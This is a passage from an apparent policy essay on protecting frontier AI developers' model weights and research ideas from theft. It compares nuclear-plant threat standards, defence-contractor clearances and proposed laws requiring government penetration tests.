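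A developer's research ideas are smaller still. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak if someone overheard a phone call. A thief might also read a screen, question a researcher at a party or hire a former employee. The experts they consulted were most worried about threats involving people, including staff who give away secrets by accident.

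A stolen idea is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a working model. But one good idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Researchers have been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the ideas behind such gains can be worth more than any single model.

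Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels, only teams that need the information receive it. At the highest level, the measures include separate staff for each of the most secret projects, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth the loss of productivity. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered advanced physical protection essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost.

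Neither a control list nor a risk-based framework is enough on its own to protect research ideas. No outsider can list in advance which of a company's ideas need protection, so the company has to make that judgement. It can then use the RAND report, which gives a set of controls for each level of attacker. A developer might reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas, but a law that covered only weights would encourage it to neglect the ideas.

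### Nuclear sites

Nuclear power plants seem a better comparison for frontier AI developers than ordinary offices, because a security failure could harm many outsiders. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The public description includes vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and well-trained armed attackers helped by an insider, but the NRC keeps the number of attackers and their weapons secret. It also sets detailed requirements for guards, barriers and staff screening, and under a 2005 law it tests each plant with a mock attack at least once every three years.

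This system addresses several problems that ordinary standards leave unsolved. The government, not the company, decides how strong an attack the plant must withstand, and therefore how much residual risk is acceptable. Attackers cannot read the full threat description to find out what it omits, and a plant can fail the mock attack even if all its paperwork is correct. Nevo also sees the NRC's rules as a precedent for exceptions to employment law that would let AI developers screen their staff more thoroughly.

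But the comparison fails for foreign governments, the most important attackers. Federal rules do not require a plant to defend against attacks by a foreign government or another enemy of the United States, because national defence is the government's job. A developer with the same exemption would not have to defend against the agencies most likely to steal its weights. The government could take over that part of the defence, but it would need access to the company's networks, because soldiers guarding the site cannot stop a remote attack.

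An armed assault is obvious and lasts minutes or hours, so a mock attack can imitate it fairly well, whereas a theft of weights may take a year and leave no visible damage. Armed attackers' abilities also change slowly, while AI can change hackers' abilities within months.

Even physical sites designed to stop a defined attacker can fail because basic controls do not work. The US Department of Energy sets its own design basis threat, which describes the attackers its nuclear sites must be able to stop. Its Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee was built to stop trained attackers. But in July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found broken cameras and a poor response to alarms.

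### Contractors with classified material

Companies that hold American military secrets face a different system. The government investigates their foreign ownership, grants security clearances to their staff and inspects their premises. A government official must also authorise any computer system that holds classified information, so the government rather than the contractor decides whether to accept the residual risk.

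Government security clearances solve part of the vetting problem that worries Thiergart and colleagues, because a government can use intelligence files that a private company can't see. But clearances normally go only to US citizens, and frontier developers employ many researchers from other countries. A government contractor can keep its secrets in closed rooms, while a frontier developer needs to run its models for customers around the world.

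Clearances do not stop every insider. Harold Martin, who worked for several contractors and had access to secrets at the National Security Agency, took classified material home for about 20 years before his arrest in 2016. Investigators seized some 50 terabytes of data from him, not all of it classified. That is many times the size of a typical frontier model, and he took it from a far more secretive organisation than any AI company. We cannot tell from cases like his how often clearances fail, because governments keep many of their losses secret.

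The government has power over contractors partly because it owns the secrets they handle, and can withdraw them or end the contract if a company breaks the rules. An AI developer owns its model weights and can sell its services elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues consider a scheme that would require developers to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. They expect only medium security from it, because a developer could avoid the rules by giving up government business.

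They expect the most from a law that would cover every developer of high-risk models and combine prescribed controls, required outcomes and risk assessment. It would include protection against states, in-person inspections and government attempts to break in, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. It would also place the heaviest burden on the industry. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measurements. Nevo wants the government to run its tests every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and real employees' credentials. A regulator would learn far more from such tests than from a certificate, though the tests would still be much shorter than the operations they imitate.
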